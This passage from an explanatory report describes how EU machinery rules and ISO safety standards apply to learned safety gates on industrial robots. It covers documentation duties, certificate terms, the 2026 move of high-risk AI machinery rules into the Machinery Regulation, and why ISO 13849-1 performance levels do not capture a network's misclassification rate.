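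The manufacturer must document its risk assessment and test results. If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the documents must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. But the regulation doesn't set a maximum collision rate or a minimum number of trials, or list which figures to report. If an independent body has approved a design, the certificate lasts at most five years, and changes that may affect compliance, which could easily include retraining a learned gate, need further approval.

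An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the EU's rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the AI Act articles that the Commission must carry over, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act.

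### Where ISO standards fit

Manufacturers can also use European "harmonised standards", many of which are adopted from ISO. These are voluntary, but a machine that meets them is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements they cover. ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades the safety functions of a control system by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At performance level d, a common requirement for robots, that probability must be below one in a million.

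That number is easy to misread in a safety claim for a learned gate because engineers calculate it largely from the failure rates of components such as relays and sensors. It does not include mistakes that a network makes while running without a fault, such as taking a person for a shadow. A gate could therefore run on level d hardware and still miss 5% of the controller's dangerous errors, so the developer has to measure the miss rate separately.
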